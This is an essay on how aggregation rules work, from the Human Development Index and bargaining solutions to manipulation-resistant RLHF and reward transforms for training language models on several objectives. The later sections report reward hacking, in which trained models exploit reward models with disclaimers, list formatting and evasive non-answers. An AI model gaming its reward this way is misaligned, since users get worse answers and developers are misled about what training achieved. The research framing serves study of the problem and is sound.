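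Anand also objects on moral grounds that, under the geometric mean, an extra year of life adds more points to the index of a rich, well-educated country than to that of a poor one. A country identical to Benin except for an income at the maximum would gain 22 per cent more points than Benin from the same extra year. Anand considers this contrary to the idea of human development, which should value a year of life equally everywhere. The objection matters to anyone who adds up points across countries. A donor maximising the total of all countries' indices would, other things equal, spend its health budget where people were already rich. The objection matters less to a government comparing its own options. If UNDP published the logarithm of the index instead, an extra year would add the same amount in countries with the same life expectancy, whatever their income, and the ranking of each country's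 options would not change. Ravallion's exchange rates are a more serious problem for an optimiser, because they determine which option scores highest.

### The replies, and the present minimum values

*What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a reply on the website of New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), defended the new index against the charge that it was unfair to poor countries, arguing that its results for Africa were hard to reconcile with a bias against the continent. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) responded by holding the 2010 data constant to isolate the effect of the formula. The geometric mean sharply lowered the index values of countries at the bottom, a disproportionate number of which were in sub-Saharan Africa.

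The isolated effect is better evidence of what the formula does, because the overall results also reflect new data and new minimum values. It is harder to say whether the effect is a bias. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and it is much lower when the components are very uneven. UNDP wanted to penalise unevenness, but a country whose income is just above the minimum will look uneven mainly because of where UNDP set the minimum.

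Ravallion proposed replacing the Human Development Index (HDI) with one of a family of indices devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. These apply a function with diminishing returns, such as a square root, to each component and average the results, so a zero in one component doesn't erase the others. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) agreed that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but found that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He traced both defects to particular axioms and showed how to construct an index with neither. His finding suggests that a rule shouldn't be judged by its trade-offs alone, although it relies on a prior view of which country rankings are sensible.

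Anand would return to the arithmetic mean, partly because the geometric mean is so sensitive to the minimum values. If the minimum income in 2010 had been $100 instead of $163, in the same dollars, Zimbabwe's geometric mean would have risen from 0.14 to about 0.27 with no change in the country. An arithmetic mean would have risen by only about 0.02.

The income minimum is now $100 in 2021 dollars. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) call the minimums "natural zeros" and give a reason for each.

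| Measure | Minimum | Maximum | Reason for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years | No country had a lower one in the 20th century |
| Expected years of schooling for children | 0 | 18 | Societies can subsist without formal education |
| Average years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 | Societies can subsist without formal education |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Official data miss much subsistence production |

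These reasons vary in strength. The lowest life expectancy on record doesn't show that a life expectancy of 21 years is almost worthless or that one of 30 is ten times as good. The reason for the income minimum is better because it concerns what the component is meant to represent. People with almost no recorded income still grow food and build houses.

Other parts of the method also limit the problems a geometric mean can cause. Income above $75,000 does not raise the index directly, so a very rich country can't keep offsetting poor health with more income. Nine countries were above that limit in 2023. UNDP used a geometric mean to combine the two measures of schooling in 2010, but it now uses an arithmetic mean. It explains that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get their children into school. In Benin, where adults average 3.2 years of schooling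 and children can expect 10.4, the education component is 0.396. A geometric mean would put it at about 0.35, and in a country where no adult had been to school it would put it at zero, however many years of schooling children could expect.

No country is now close to where Zimbabwe was. Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026) reports that values in the 2026 edition run from 0.975 for Iceland to 0.410 for South Sudan. Since no component can exceed 1, an index of 0.410 means that none of South Sudan's components is below 0.410³, or about 0.07. A different minimum would still change the published figures noticeably. Returning to the pre-2010 life-expectancy range of 25 to 85 years would lower Benin's index by about 0.009. By comparison, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) shows that the global index rose by 0.001 in 2025.

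### Offsets and floors in two related indices

UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted index, and here zeros are common, because the calculation uses individual people's schooling and many adults have had none. For each component, UNDP measures inequality as

1 − (geometric mean / arithmetic mean)

across the population and reduces the component by that proportion. One person with no schooling would make the geometric mean zero and the measured inequality 100 per cent. UNDP therefore adds one year to everybody's schooling, which is the log(x + e) repair with e = 1.

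The size of the offset has a large effect on measured inequality. If half of a country's adults have no schooling and the other half have ten years, measured inequality is 45 per cent with an offset of one year, 80 per cent with a tenth of a year and 94 per cent with a hundredth. In Nepal in 2023, education was the most unequal component, at 39.8 per cent, and adjusting all three components for inequality reduced the country's index from 0.622 to 0.437. In a passage that Anand quotes, Sabina Alkire and James Foster, the economists whose method UNDP adopted, acknowledge that replacing zeros with different values changes the ranking of countries.

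The Gender Inequality Index uses a floor instead. UNDP raises any indicator below 0.1 per cent, including women's share of parliamentary seats, to 0.1 per cent. In 2010 it explained that a geometric mean cannot have zero values and that women have some political influence even in countries without female members of parliament. Anand asks why the floor is not 0.01 or 0.001 per cent. The share of seats enters the women's part of the index with an exponent of one sixth, so for a country with no women in parliament, lowering the floor to 0.01 per cent would reduce that part by 32 per cent, and lowering it to 0.001 per cent would reduce it by 54 per cent.

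Replacing only exact zeros can be worse than using an offset or a floor. Anand credits the economist Amartya Sen with pointing out that the score then jumps at zero. If a designer replaces 0 with 1 but leaves other values unchanged, an option with a value of 0.5 scores lower than one with a value of 0, so an optimiser can raise the score by reducing 0.5 to 0. A floor of 1 prevents this by raising 0.5 to 1 as well, but changes below the floor then have no effect on the score.

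Anand rejects all such replacements. He argues that if the zeros in the data are valid and an index can't handle them, the analyst should discard the index rather than change the data. In his own study of incomes in Malaysia, where some people had no income, he dropped the inequality measures that could not include them. His argument is convincing when a zero records a true absence, but weaker when it stands for a small unmeasured amount, because an offset can then serve as an estimate of that amount. Anand's answer, in the case of women's political influence, is to define the missing quantity and measure it for every country.

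Where nobody can do that, a designer can at least check what an offset implies. If the offset adds one year to everybody's schooling, going from no school to one year counts as much as going from 5 years to 11, since both changes double the adjusted figure. If it adds a tenth of a year, the first year counts as much as going from 1 year to 12. A designer who finds the second comparison absurd has a reason to prefer the larger offset.

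## Strategic misreporting when the objectives belong to people

A person has no reason to lie to an optimiser that serves only them, because a false report would only make it pursue something they don't want. But when an optimiser serves several people, one of them can gain a larger share at the others' expense by misreporting what they want, and which false reports achieve this depends on the aggregation rule.

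Suppose two research teams divide 12 hours of computing time a day, and every hour is equally useful to both. If both value an hour at 1 point, every division has the same total score. When the division is chosen to maximise the sum, a team that reports 2 points per hour gets all 12 hours, which gives the other team a reason to report 3. When it is chosen to maximise the smaller of the two scores, a team gets more time by understating. If the first team reports half a point per hour, it gets 8 hours and the other team gets 4, because that division makes their reported scores equal. Maximising the product gives each team 6 hours, whatever scale it reports.

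### How to manipulate the product

A party can still gain under the product by overstating its fallback, getting its objective counted twice, or understating its aversion to risk.

A team's fallback is the time it would have without an agreement, and Nash's rule measures each team's gain from its fallback. If the second team claims that it could get 4 hours elsewhere, the rule maximises x(8 − x), where x is the first team's time, and the division becomes (4, 8). Each team gets its fallback plus half of the remaining hours, so claiming an extra hour of fallback gains a team half an hour. If both teams claim 4 hours, the division returns to (6, 6). If both claim 7, no division gives both teams what they claim, and they reach no agreement.

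This response is reasonable when the fallback is real. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and Risk Sensitivity*, presents a new bargaining solution and says one of its merits is that a party's payoff rises with its fallback. But if the talks succeed, nobody finds out whether the party's claim about its fallback was true.

A team can be counted twice by registering some of its members, who share its wishes, as a separate party. The rule then maximises x²(12 − x), which gives the team 8 hours and the other side 4. With k entries the team gets 12k/(k + 1) hours, so five entries give it 10.

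| Rule | First team doubles its points per hour | Second team claims a fallback of 4 hours | First team counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (12, 0) | Divisions still tie | (12, 0) |
| Product | (6, 6) | (4, 8) | (8, 4) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6, 6) | (4, 8) | (6, 6) |
| Minimum | (4, 8) | (4, 8) | (6, 6) |

Risk aversion matters because utilities in Nash's model describe choices between gambles. Suppose two people divide a pie of size 1. The first person's utility is her share, x, and the second person's is the square root of his share, √(1 − x). He would accept a guaranteed quarter of the pie in place of an even chance of all or nothing. The product x√(1 − x) is highest at x = 2/3, so he gets one third. If he claims that his utility is 1 − x, he gets half.

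He loses out by being honest because a 1 per cent cut in his share lowers his utility by only about half a per cent, and the product depends on percentage changes in utility. If he reports his utility as his share raised to the power a, he gets a/(1 + a) of the pie, so the exponent works like a weight. Without lotteries, reporting a = 2 would get him two thirds, as if he counted twice. Theorists usually exclude such reports by requiring concave utility functions, for which an extra slice never adds more utility than the slice before it.

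### When everyone misreports

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent. A party can therefore gain by reporting less risk aversion than it has, as Kıbrıs (2002) points out in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this incentive under Nash's rule in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Under that rule, a party's best report, whatever the others report, is the least concave utility function that fits its preferences. With a single good, everyone reports a linear utility function and the parties get equal shares. In the pie example, lying raises the risk-averse person's share from a third to a half, which seems a loss only if one thinks that cautious people deserve less.

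Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found an exception when some agreements, such as a joint venture that may lose money, can leave a party worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse party then needs better terms before it will sign, so a party can benefit from exaggerating its caution. A designer who suspects that people misstate their attitude to risk therefore can't tell whether they are overstating or understating their caution without knowing which agreements are possible.

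With several goods, people can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single report is best whatever the others say. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) analysed two people who choose which utility functions to report, under a class of rules that includes Nash's. In one equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own report, they get the division that a market would produce if they had equal incomes and bought what they truly wanted.

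The market result comes from people reporting fixed exchange rates between goods. If Bob reports that an apple is always worth two pears to him, any bargain must give him goods worth at least as much, at that rate, as the ones he started with. Ann can trade with him only at that rate or one worse for her, so the best she can get is the bundle she would buy at those prices. If Ann reports the same rate, Bob is in the same position.

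Kıbrıs extended the result to more people and to public goods, such as a park that everyone uses. With public goods, the result can fail even for two people, and the outcome need not be Pareto-optimal, unless both people prefer any bundle with some of each good to any bundle that lacks one. This is worrying for a shared chatbot, which is more like a public good than a good that people divide, because everyone gets the same model.

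### How much one lie can gain

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) measures how much one voter can gain by lying. Voters mark the projects they like, and a voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to those projects. Brandl and colleagues had already proved that no rule can prevent voters from gaining by lying, always select a Pareto-optimal division and give every voter some utility. Maximising the sum of utilities meets the first two conditions, because voters who can only mark projects cannot exaggerate how much they like them, but it can leave a minority with nothing.

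In one of their examples, seven voters divide a budget among projects a, b and c. Two approve only a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. A rule that maximises the lowest utility, then the next-lowest, gives 1/2 of the budget to a and 1/2 to c, so the voter who approves b and c has a utility of 1/2. If she hides her support for c, the rule gives 1/3 to each project and her utility rises to 2/3, because the last voter's approval keeps c funded. Under a rule that maximises the product of utilities, the same lie raises her utility from 1/3 to 3/7.

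The two rules differ much more in the worst case. A lie can at most double a voter's utility under the product, however many voters and projects there are, but the largest possible gain under the minimum-first rule grows in proportion to the number of projects. Aziz and colleagues also simulated votes and found that someone could almost always gain by lying under either rule, but the gains under the product were never large.

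They also prove that no rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the voters' utilities can guarantee a factor below 2. This result covers every power mean with a finite exponent below 1, so moving the exponent close to 1 does not gradually bring the rule closer to the sum's resistance to misreporting.

The factor of 2 holds for any concave, non-negative utility function voters might report, so it covers lies about risk aversion but not false fallbacks or extra registrations. If six parties divide 12 hours equally, each gets 2. A party that successfully claims a fallback of 10 gets 10 hours plus a sixth of the remaining two, more than five times its honest share. A party that registers five times gets 6 hours, three times its honest share.

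### Discarding part of each share

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed a partial allocation mechanism that makes honesty the best choice without using payments. With equal weights, it works as follows:

1. Divide the goods by the Nash product, using the reported values.
2. For each party, calculate how the Nash product would divide the goods if that party were absent.
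3. Multiply the other parties' values in step 1 together, and divide the result by the product of their values in step 2. Give the party this fraction of its share from step 1, and discard the rest.

Step 1 gives each team 6 hours. Without the first team, the second would have all 12, so the first team keeps 6/12 of its share, or 3 hours. By the same calculation, the second team also keeps 3 hours. The mechanism discards the other 6 hours.

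Lying doesn't help a party, because an honest report makes step 1 maximise the value that the party finally gets. This value is the party's true value for its share in step 1, times the product of the others' reported values in step 1, divided by a number that the party cannot influence. Taking a larger share makes the others worse off, which reduces the fraction that the party keeps.

Every party receives at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what the Nash product would give it under honest reports. With two equal parties, the guarantee is one half. Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee n parties more than (n + 1)/(2n) of that value, which is three quarters for two parties and approaches one half as n grows. The proofs of honesty and of the 1/e guarantee first assume that doubling a party's bundle doubles its value, but both results also hold when doubling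 any bundle multiplies its value by some other fixed factor.

The loss is large when there is only one good, because the ordinary product gives each team 6 hours even if both lie about their risk aversion. The mechanism also doesn't stop a team from registering twice. If the first team does so, step 1 gives each of the three entries 4 hours, and each keeps (4 × 4)/(6 × 6), or four ninths, of that. The team ends up with about 3.6 hours instead of 3. Cole and colleagues let the mechanism set each party's weight because they could not trust the parties to report it truthfully.

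### Language models trained on several people's judgements

Discarding part of a share is impossible when everyone gets the same language model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore asked what training can achieve without discarding anything. In their model, each labeller compares fixed pairs of answers and wants the trained model to suit their own preferences. A labeller can exaggerate a preference by picking the preferred answer more consistently. Under the standard formula, picking an answer 95 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent makes a 1-point preference look like a 2.9-point one.

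They show that labellers can manipulate two existing methods, one that maximises average welfare and one that maximises minimum welfare. Under the first, a single labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by reporting a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeller, cares about.

But making honesty every labeller's best choice can also reduce welfare. In the worst case, any method that does so achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labellers. The proof treats training as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate either follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options.

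As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each labeller cares about each feature and use the median. A labeller already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating further. Lying brings little benefit when there are enough varied comparisons, and the result approaches the best policy when there are also many labellers. The guarantee assumes that a policy can vary each feature independently. That is doubtful for chatbots, whose answers can rarely become more detailed without also becoming longer.

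If the truth can be checked later, a platform can reward accuracy instead. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service whose users judge which of two statements about traffic is correct. The service trains its language model on a weighted average of their judgements, later checks the judgements against road sensors, and gives more weight to the users who were right. Hao and Duan prove that users who want influence then do best by being honest, and that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the same setting, using the median continues to incur a loss because it never gives full weight to the most accurate user. However, no sensor can check whether an answer was tactful. Another option is to pay users, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes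 for several reward models, as well as older schemes that elicit honest opinions without a known truth.

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) explains that the standard method then ranks answers by average win rate against the others, much like the Borda count in voting. A labeller can therefore help a favourite answer by ranking its closest rival below answers they consider worse. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that choosing whom to ask and how to combine their replies is part of designing the system.

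Near-copies of an answer also affect win rates. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 75 per cent prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60 per cent and B's is 57.5 per cent. If someone adds a copy of C, A stays at 60 per cent but B rises to about 63 per cent and takes first place. Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that resemble others. In a test on a single prompt, with language models as annotators, copies changed the rewards much less than they did under the standard method.

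Advertisers might submit language models instead of judgements. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) designed an auction in which bids set each model's weight in choosing the next word. If the auction averages the models' probabilities, a higher bid always moves the result towards the bidder's wishes, so payments can be set as in a second-price auction. A geometric mean doesn't guarantee this. If two models give three words probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), an equal geometric blend, rescaled to add up to 1, gives the third word 0.15, although both bidders wanted 0.1.

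### Distortions that need no liar

Hiding support for a project that someone else will fund, or marking down a close rival, makes sense only if a person anticipates what others will report. Stretched scales, shifted zeros, duplicates and changes of curvature, however, can arise by accident. For example, an engineer who records one objective as the square root of the original measure changes the product in the same way as a person who reports being risk-averse. Near-copies of an answer can appear in training data because one language model wrote many of the answers.

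Overlapping measures are probably the easiest accident to miss. A company might score a chatbot for politeness and for lack of toxicity, and an insult lowers both. Even a partial overlap can change the result. If the first team's benefit in the 12-hour example enters the product once as x and again as √x, which responds half as strongly in percentage terms, the division moves from (6, 6) to (7.2, 4.8).

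Mechanisms that reward honesty don't help here, because nobody is lying. The designer has to look for the overlap. A high correlation between two measures suggests overlap but doesn't prove it, since a well-researched answer may score highly for both accuracy and usefulness even though they are different things. A better test is to change one feature of an answer, such as by removing an insult, and see whether both scores change.

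## Logarithmic transforms in the training of AI systems

The plain logarithm has no value at zero or below, so developers cannot apply it to reward-model scores, which are often negative. Its diminishing returns are still useful in training because they shift effort from objectives that score well to those that score badly. Researchers have proposed functions that flatten at high values, as the logarithm does, but stay finite at low ones. Developers transform each objective separately and add the results. Three such functions differ mainly in how steeply they fall as an objective gets worse.

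### The log-sigmoid transform

A reward model ranks answers in the same order if someone applies an increasing function to its scores, but training on the new scores can give a different result. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a function from what training should achieve. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the standard model of comparisons, the probability of this is

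P(good) = σ(r − s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

r is the answer's score and s is the reference answer's score. The derivation then has four steps.

1. The goal is a model that writes what the starting model would write if someone kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability is then proportional to its probability under the starting model times P(good).
2. Training on a reward u with a drift penalty of strength 1 gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(u).
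3. The two agree if exp(u) = P(good), so the right reward is u = log σ(r − s).
4. With several objectives, an answer should be good on every count. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is log σ(r₁ − s₁) + … + log σ(rₙ − sₙ).

Adding the transformed scores is therefore the product rule again, with probabilities as the objectives.

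Suppose people would judge one answer helpful with probability 0.9 and harmless with probability 0.9, and another helpful with probability 0.45 and harmless with probability 0.99. The sum of the raw scores, measured from the reference answers, is the logarithm of the product of the odds. The odds are 9 and 9 for the first answer and 9/11 and 99 for the second, so both products are 81 and the answers tie. The transformed sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, which is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.4455 for the second. With a drift penalty of strength 1, training on the transformed sum therefore raises the first answer's probability by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the second's. Odds have no upper limit, so a very high raw score on one objective can make up for a poor one on the other. The transform limits this because a probability cannot exceed 1.

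The same limit matters with a single objective. Raising an answer's probability of being good from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its odds by 10, and training on raw scores would make the answer 10 times as likely relative to the starting model. Training on the transformed scores would make it 1.01 times as likely. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can tell two such answers apart, so training on the raw scores would change the model a lot in response to noise.

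Far below the reference, log σ(z) is almost exactly z, so the transform has little effect. An answer 6 points below the reference on both objectives has a transformed sum of −12.0, while an answer 10 points below on one and 2 below on the other has a sum of −12.1. A model whose answers are poor on both objectives is therefore in effect training on a plain sum, which gives the weaker objective very little protection.

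### Independent judgements and the reference answer

The independence assumption requires that, for any particular answer, a judgement of its helpfulness carries no information about the judgement of its harmlessness. It still allows helpful answers to be more harmful on average. The assumption is doubtful if some judges are stricter than others, because a lenient judge will tend to approve an answer on both counts.

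In the example above, assuming independence does not change the ranking. Whatever the dependence, the probability that an answer is good on both counts is between 0.8 and 0.9 for the first answer and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the second. But a third answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 0.36 under the formula, below the second answer's 0.4455. If the same people approve it on both counts, the true probability is 0.6 and it should rank above the second. The error is largest when measures overlap, since a measure that duplicates another turns 0.6 into 0.36. The training data could not show the dependence, because people had compared answers for helpfulness in one dataset and for harmlessness in another.

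The choice of reference answer matters just as much. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting model and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores. Each question needs its own reference because a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same question, so its scores for one question may be shifted relative to its scores for another. When they used a reference of 0 for every question, training on the transformed scores gave worse results than training on the raw scores.

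With several objectives, the references take the place of weights. For an answer that scores 2 points above the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, one more point of helpfulness is worth one point of harmlessness. If the developers raise the helpfulness reference by 2 points, it becomes worth about four. Wang and colleagues set a somewhat higher reference for helpfulness, at the 75th percentile, because the best weighted sum in their RLHF experiment gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6.

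### Tests of the log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with two reward models of 220 million parameters each. They judged its answers with a larger reward model that was not used in training, and counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of up to 191 sampled answers. It had an advantage even when the trained model had drifted little from the starting model, which suggests that better balance was responsible. The advantage became much larger with further drift, where the model trained on raw scores had begun to exploit the reward models. In tests on one objective at a time, training on raw scores also led the model to format its answers as lists and to tell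 users to consult a therapist or lawyer, and the transform reduced both habits.

These results favour the transform partly because a win required success on both counts, which is what the transform is designed to produce. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human comparisons as the small ones, so it could not detect errors in those comparisons.

A later test by another group was less favourable to the log-sigmoid transform. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a single reward and compared several ways of reshaping it. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then judged the trained models' answers against the starting model's, with a correction for length. Training on the raw reward gave a win rate of only 0.1 per cent. The log-sigmoid transform raised this to 47.6 per cent, still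 slightly worse than the starting model. Averaging several reward models reached 60.7 per cent, and Fu and colleagues' own method, which uses σ(r − s) without the logarithm, did best at 70.8 per cent.

They argue that a reward should have both an upper and a lower limit, because extreme rewards destabilise the predictions of the critic, a second network that their training algorithm uses to predict future rewards. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. It can also still be exploited below the reference, where a trick that raises a poor answer's score raises the reward by almost as much. The advantage of the bounded reward over raw scores was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic.

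Fu and colleagues tested only one reward at a time, so their result does not show how to combine several. Adding bounded rewards would remove the requirement that an answer be good on every count. An answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05 would score 1.04, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 would score 1.00, although the second is about five times as likely to be good on both counts. Multiplying the probabilities would keep the requirement and the bounds, but when two or more probabilities are close to zero, a small change in any one of them barely changes the product.

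### The Inada transform

In economics, the Inada conditions describe a person for whom the first bit of a good is enormously valuable and further amounts are worth less and less. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, built a transform on this idea. With the settings they preferred, it turns a score r into

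- log(1 + r − t) if r is above a threshold t, and
- 2(r − t) if r is at or below it.

Each further point is worth less than the last above the threshold, which stands for a satisfactory answer, and a constant 2 below it. The transform therefore drops the most extreme Inada condition, under which the value of one more unit of a good rises without limit as the good runs out. This avoids the logarithm's failure at zero. The general version allows any function with constant relative risk aversion in place of the logarithm, and any penalty factor in place of the 2.

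Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on the sum of a transformed harmlessness score, with t = 0, and an untransformed helpfulness score. A larger Gemma model compared its answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the untransformed scores. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transform won 75 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. But 55 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34 per cent of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11 per cent.

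The plain sum was a weak baseline, because training on it had produced obvious reward hacking. When asked about hot dog toppings, the model trained on it offered pleasantries, a smiley and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, while the model trained on the transformed reward suggested onions and garlic powder.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed parts of the transform. When they lowered the penalty factor from 2 to 1 and kept the logarithm, the model began to evade questions. It won 88 per cent of the untied comparisons on harmlessness but only 7 per cent on helpfulness. Evasive answers score well on harmlessness because an answer that says nothing is unlikely to do harm. Yet the change should have favoured helpfulness, because with a factor of 1 a point of harmlessness is never worth more than under the plain sum, and above the threshold it is worth less. The formula alone therefore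 cannot explain the evasion, which more likely came from the path that training happened to take.

Other results in the same paper support this reading. To find good settings, Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried 24 combinations for harmlessness and 18 for helpfulness. With a straight line on both sides of the threshold and a factor of 1, the transform reduces to r − t, which subtracts the same constant from every answer's score. This cannot change which policy is best, so runs with these settings show how much the results vary when the objective stays the same.

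| Change to the plain sum | Wins on harmlessness (%) | Wins on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred transform of harmlessness | 75 | 52 |
| The same with a penalty factor of 1 | 88 | 7 |
| The same with a straight line instead of the logarithm | 65 | 60 |
| Add 10 to every harmlessness score | 66 | 51 |
| Add 1 to every harmlessness score | 47 | 67 |
| Add 3 to every helpfulness score | 75 | 52 |

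Adding 3 to every helpfulness score gave the same two win rates as the preferred transform. A constant can still affect training before the algorithm has learned what reward to expect, and the rest of the effect may be chance. The headline result is therefore weak evidence for the transform, particularly since it comes from the best of many settings. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the settings. The logarithm itself seems to have contributed little, since a straight line with a penalty factor of 2 did almost as well on average.

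The preferred version also leaves much to exploit. Below the threshold, a gain of 2 points in helpfulness always makes up for a loss of 1 point in harmlessness, and the helpfulness score has no upper limit. A score of 0 may also mean different things for different questions, which is why Wang and colleagues' transform failed with a fixed reference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues nevertheless use a fixed threshold, which they chose by experiment, and present it as more principled and scalable than a separate reference for each question.

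### The split exponential-logarithmic function

An older design makes losses count for much more. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, wanted a compromise between the sum and the minimum that would not require a threshold for each objective. Their function is

- log(1 + x) if x is above 0, and
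- 1 − exp(−x) if x is at or below 0.

The two pieces meet at zero with the same slope. Gains have diminishing returns, while each further loss hurts more than the one before.

The table compares the three functions by their exchange rates, meaning the number of points on the better objective that offset one point on the worse one. The rates apply to small changes and assume that developers use the same function for both objectives.

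| Position of the two objectives | Log-sigmoid | Inada | Split function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 5 below zero, the other 5 above | 148 | 12 | 890 |
| One 5 below zero, the other 1 below | 1.4 | 1 | 55 |

Here zero means the reference or threshold. When both objectives are below it, only the split function strongly favours the worse one.

Smith and colleagues tested it in four small grid worlds from earlier research on avoiding side effects. In the two bottle worlds, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and sometimes drops one, which it can pick up again in one world but not in the other. In Sokoban, it has to move a box out of the way, and the quickest push traps the box permanently in a corner. In Doors, it can take a short cut but should close the doors behind it. The agent receives one score for the task and another for its impact on its surroundings. The researchers judged it by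 a third score, which penalised lasting damage and was hidden from the agent.

The main alternative was a threshold rule that first brings the impact score up to a set level and then maximises the task score. After 5,000 rounds of learning, the threshold rule and the best of the new functions differed very little, though their average scores during learning differed more.

| World | Split function | Threshold rule | Plain sum |
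|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 | 10.8 | −15.0 |

With breakable bottles, the agent trained with the threshold rule made slow and uneven progress on the task while it was still learning to meet the impact requirement. The split function gave credit for both from the start. To check this explanation, Smith and colleagues rounded the impact estimates before transforming them, so the agent could no longer detect small changes. Rounding to the nearest whole number lowered the score from 6.6 to 4.1, and rounding to the nearest hundred lowered it to 1.4.

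The split function failed in Sokoban because of the units of the impact score. Multiplying that score by 10 raised the function's result from −10.3 to 10.9, slightly better than the threshold rule. Multiplying it by 100 gave only 3.8, and in the world with breakable bottles it gave −3.5, against 6.1 for the plain sum. The exponential makes the function extremely sensitive to scale. After the transform, a loss of 1 becomes about −1.7, while a loss of 10 becomes about −22,000. A gain of 4.6 on another objective is enough to offset a loss of 1, but offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 190 million. The function can therefore act almost like a plain sum or almost like a veto, depending on the units.

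The results also depended on where Smith and colleagues applied the function. In the main experiment, they applied it to the agent's estimates of total future reward. When they applied it to each reward as it arrived, the advantage with breakable bottles disappeared. The two versions do not generally agree in the long run, although Smith and colleagues expected them to. For example, three losses of 1 become a total penalty of about 5 if the agent transforms each one separately, and about 19 if it adds them up first.

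These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and we can learn little from them about how the function would work with a language model. A reward model can easily give a score of −10, which the function would turn into a penalty in the tens of thousands. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty this large would destabilise training that relies on a critic.

### Later rules with scores between 0 and 1

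Several later designs avoid unlimited penalties by first converting every objective to a scale from 0 to 1. *C-MORAL* (2026) does this with sigmoid functions in a system that trains a language model to improve molecules. Training on the arithmetic mean had reduced similarity to the original molecule, one of the goals, from 0.58 to 0.35 under one training algorithm and to 0.28 under another. A non-linear rule kept similarity close to its starting value.

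*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a recommendation-ranking system that combines objectives with a weighted geometric mean. It raises very low scores to a small positive floor so that one zero doesn't make the combined score zero. The system first rescales the scores on each objective within each group of sampled rankings, so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. This removes arbitrary units but can magnify noise. If three rankings score 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 on an objective, their rescaled scores are roughly 0, 0.5 and 1, and the first ranking gets the floor score although it is hardly worse than the others.

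OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) deliberately keeps the reward at zero for unsafe answers, however helpful they are. Unhelpful answers get little reward even if they are safe. To discourage evasion, the helpfulness score also gives credit for safe alternatives when a direct answer would be dangerous. The drawback is that all clearly unsafe answers get the same reward, which matters less if the model already produces some safe answers to most questions.

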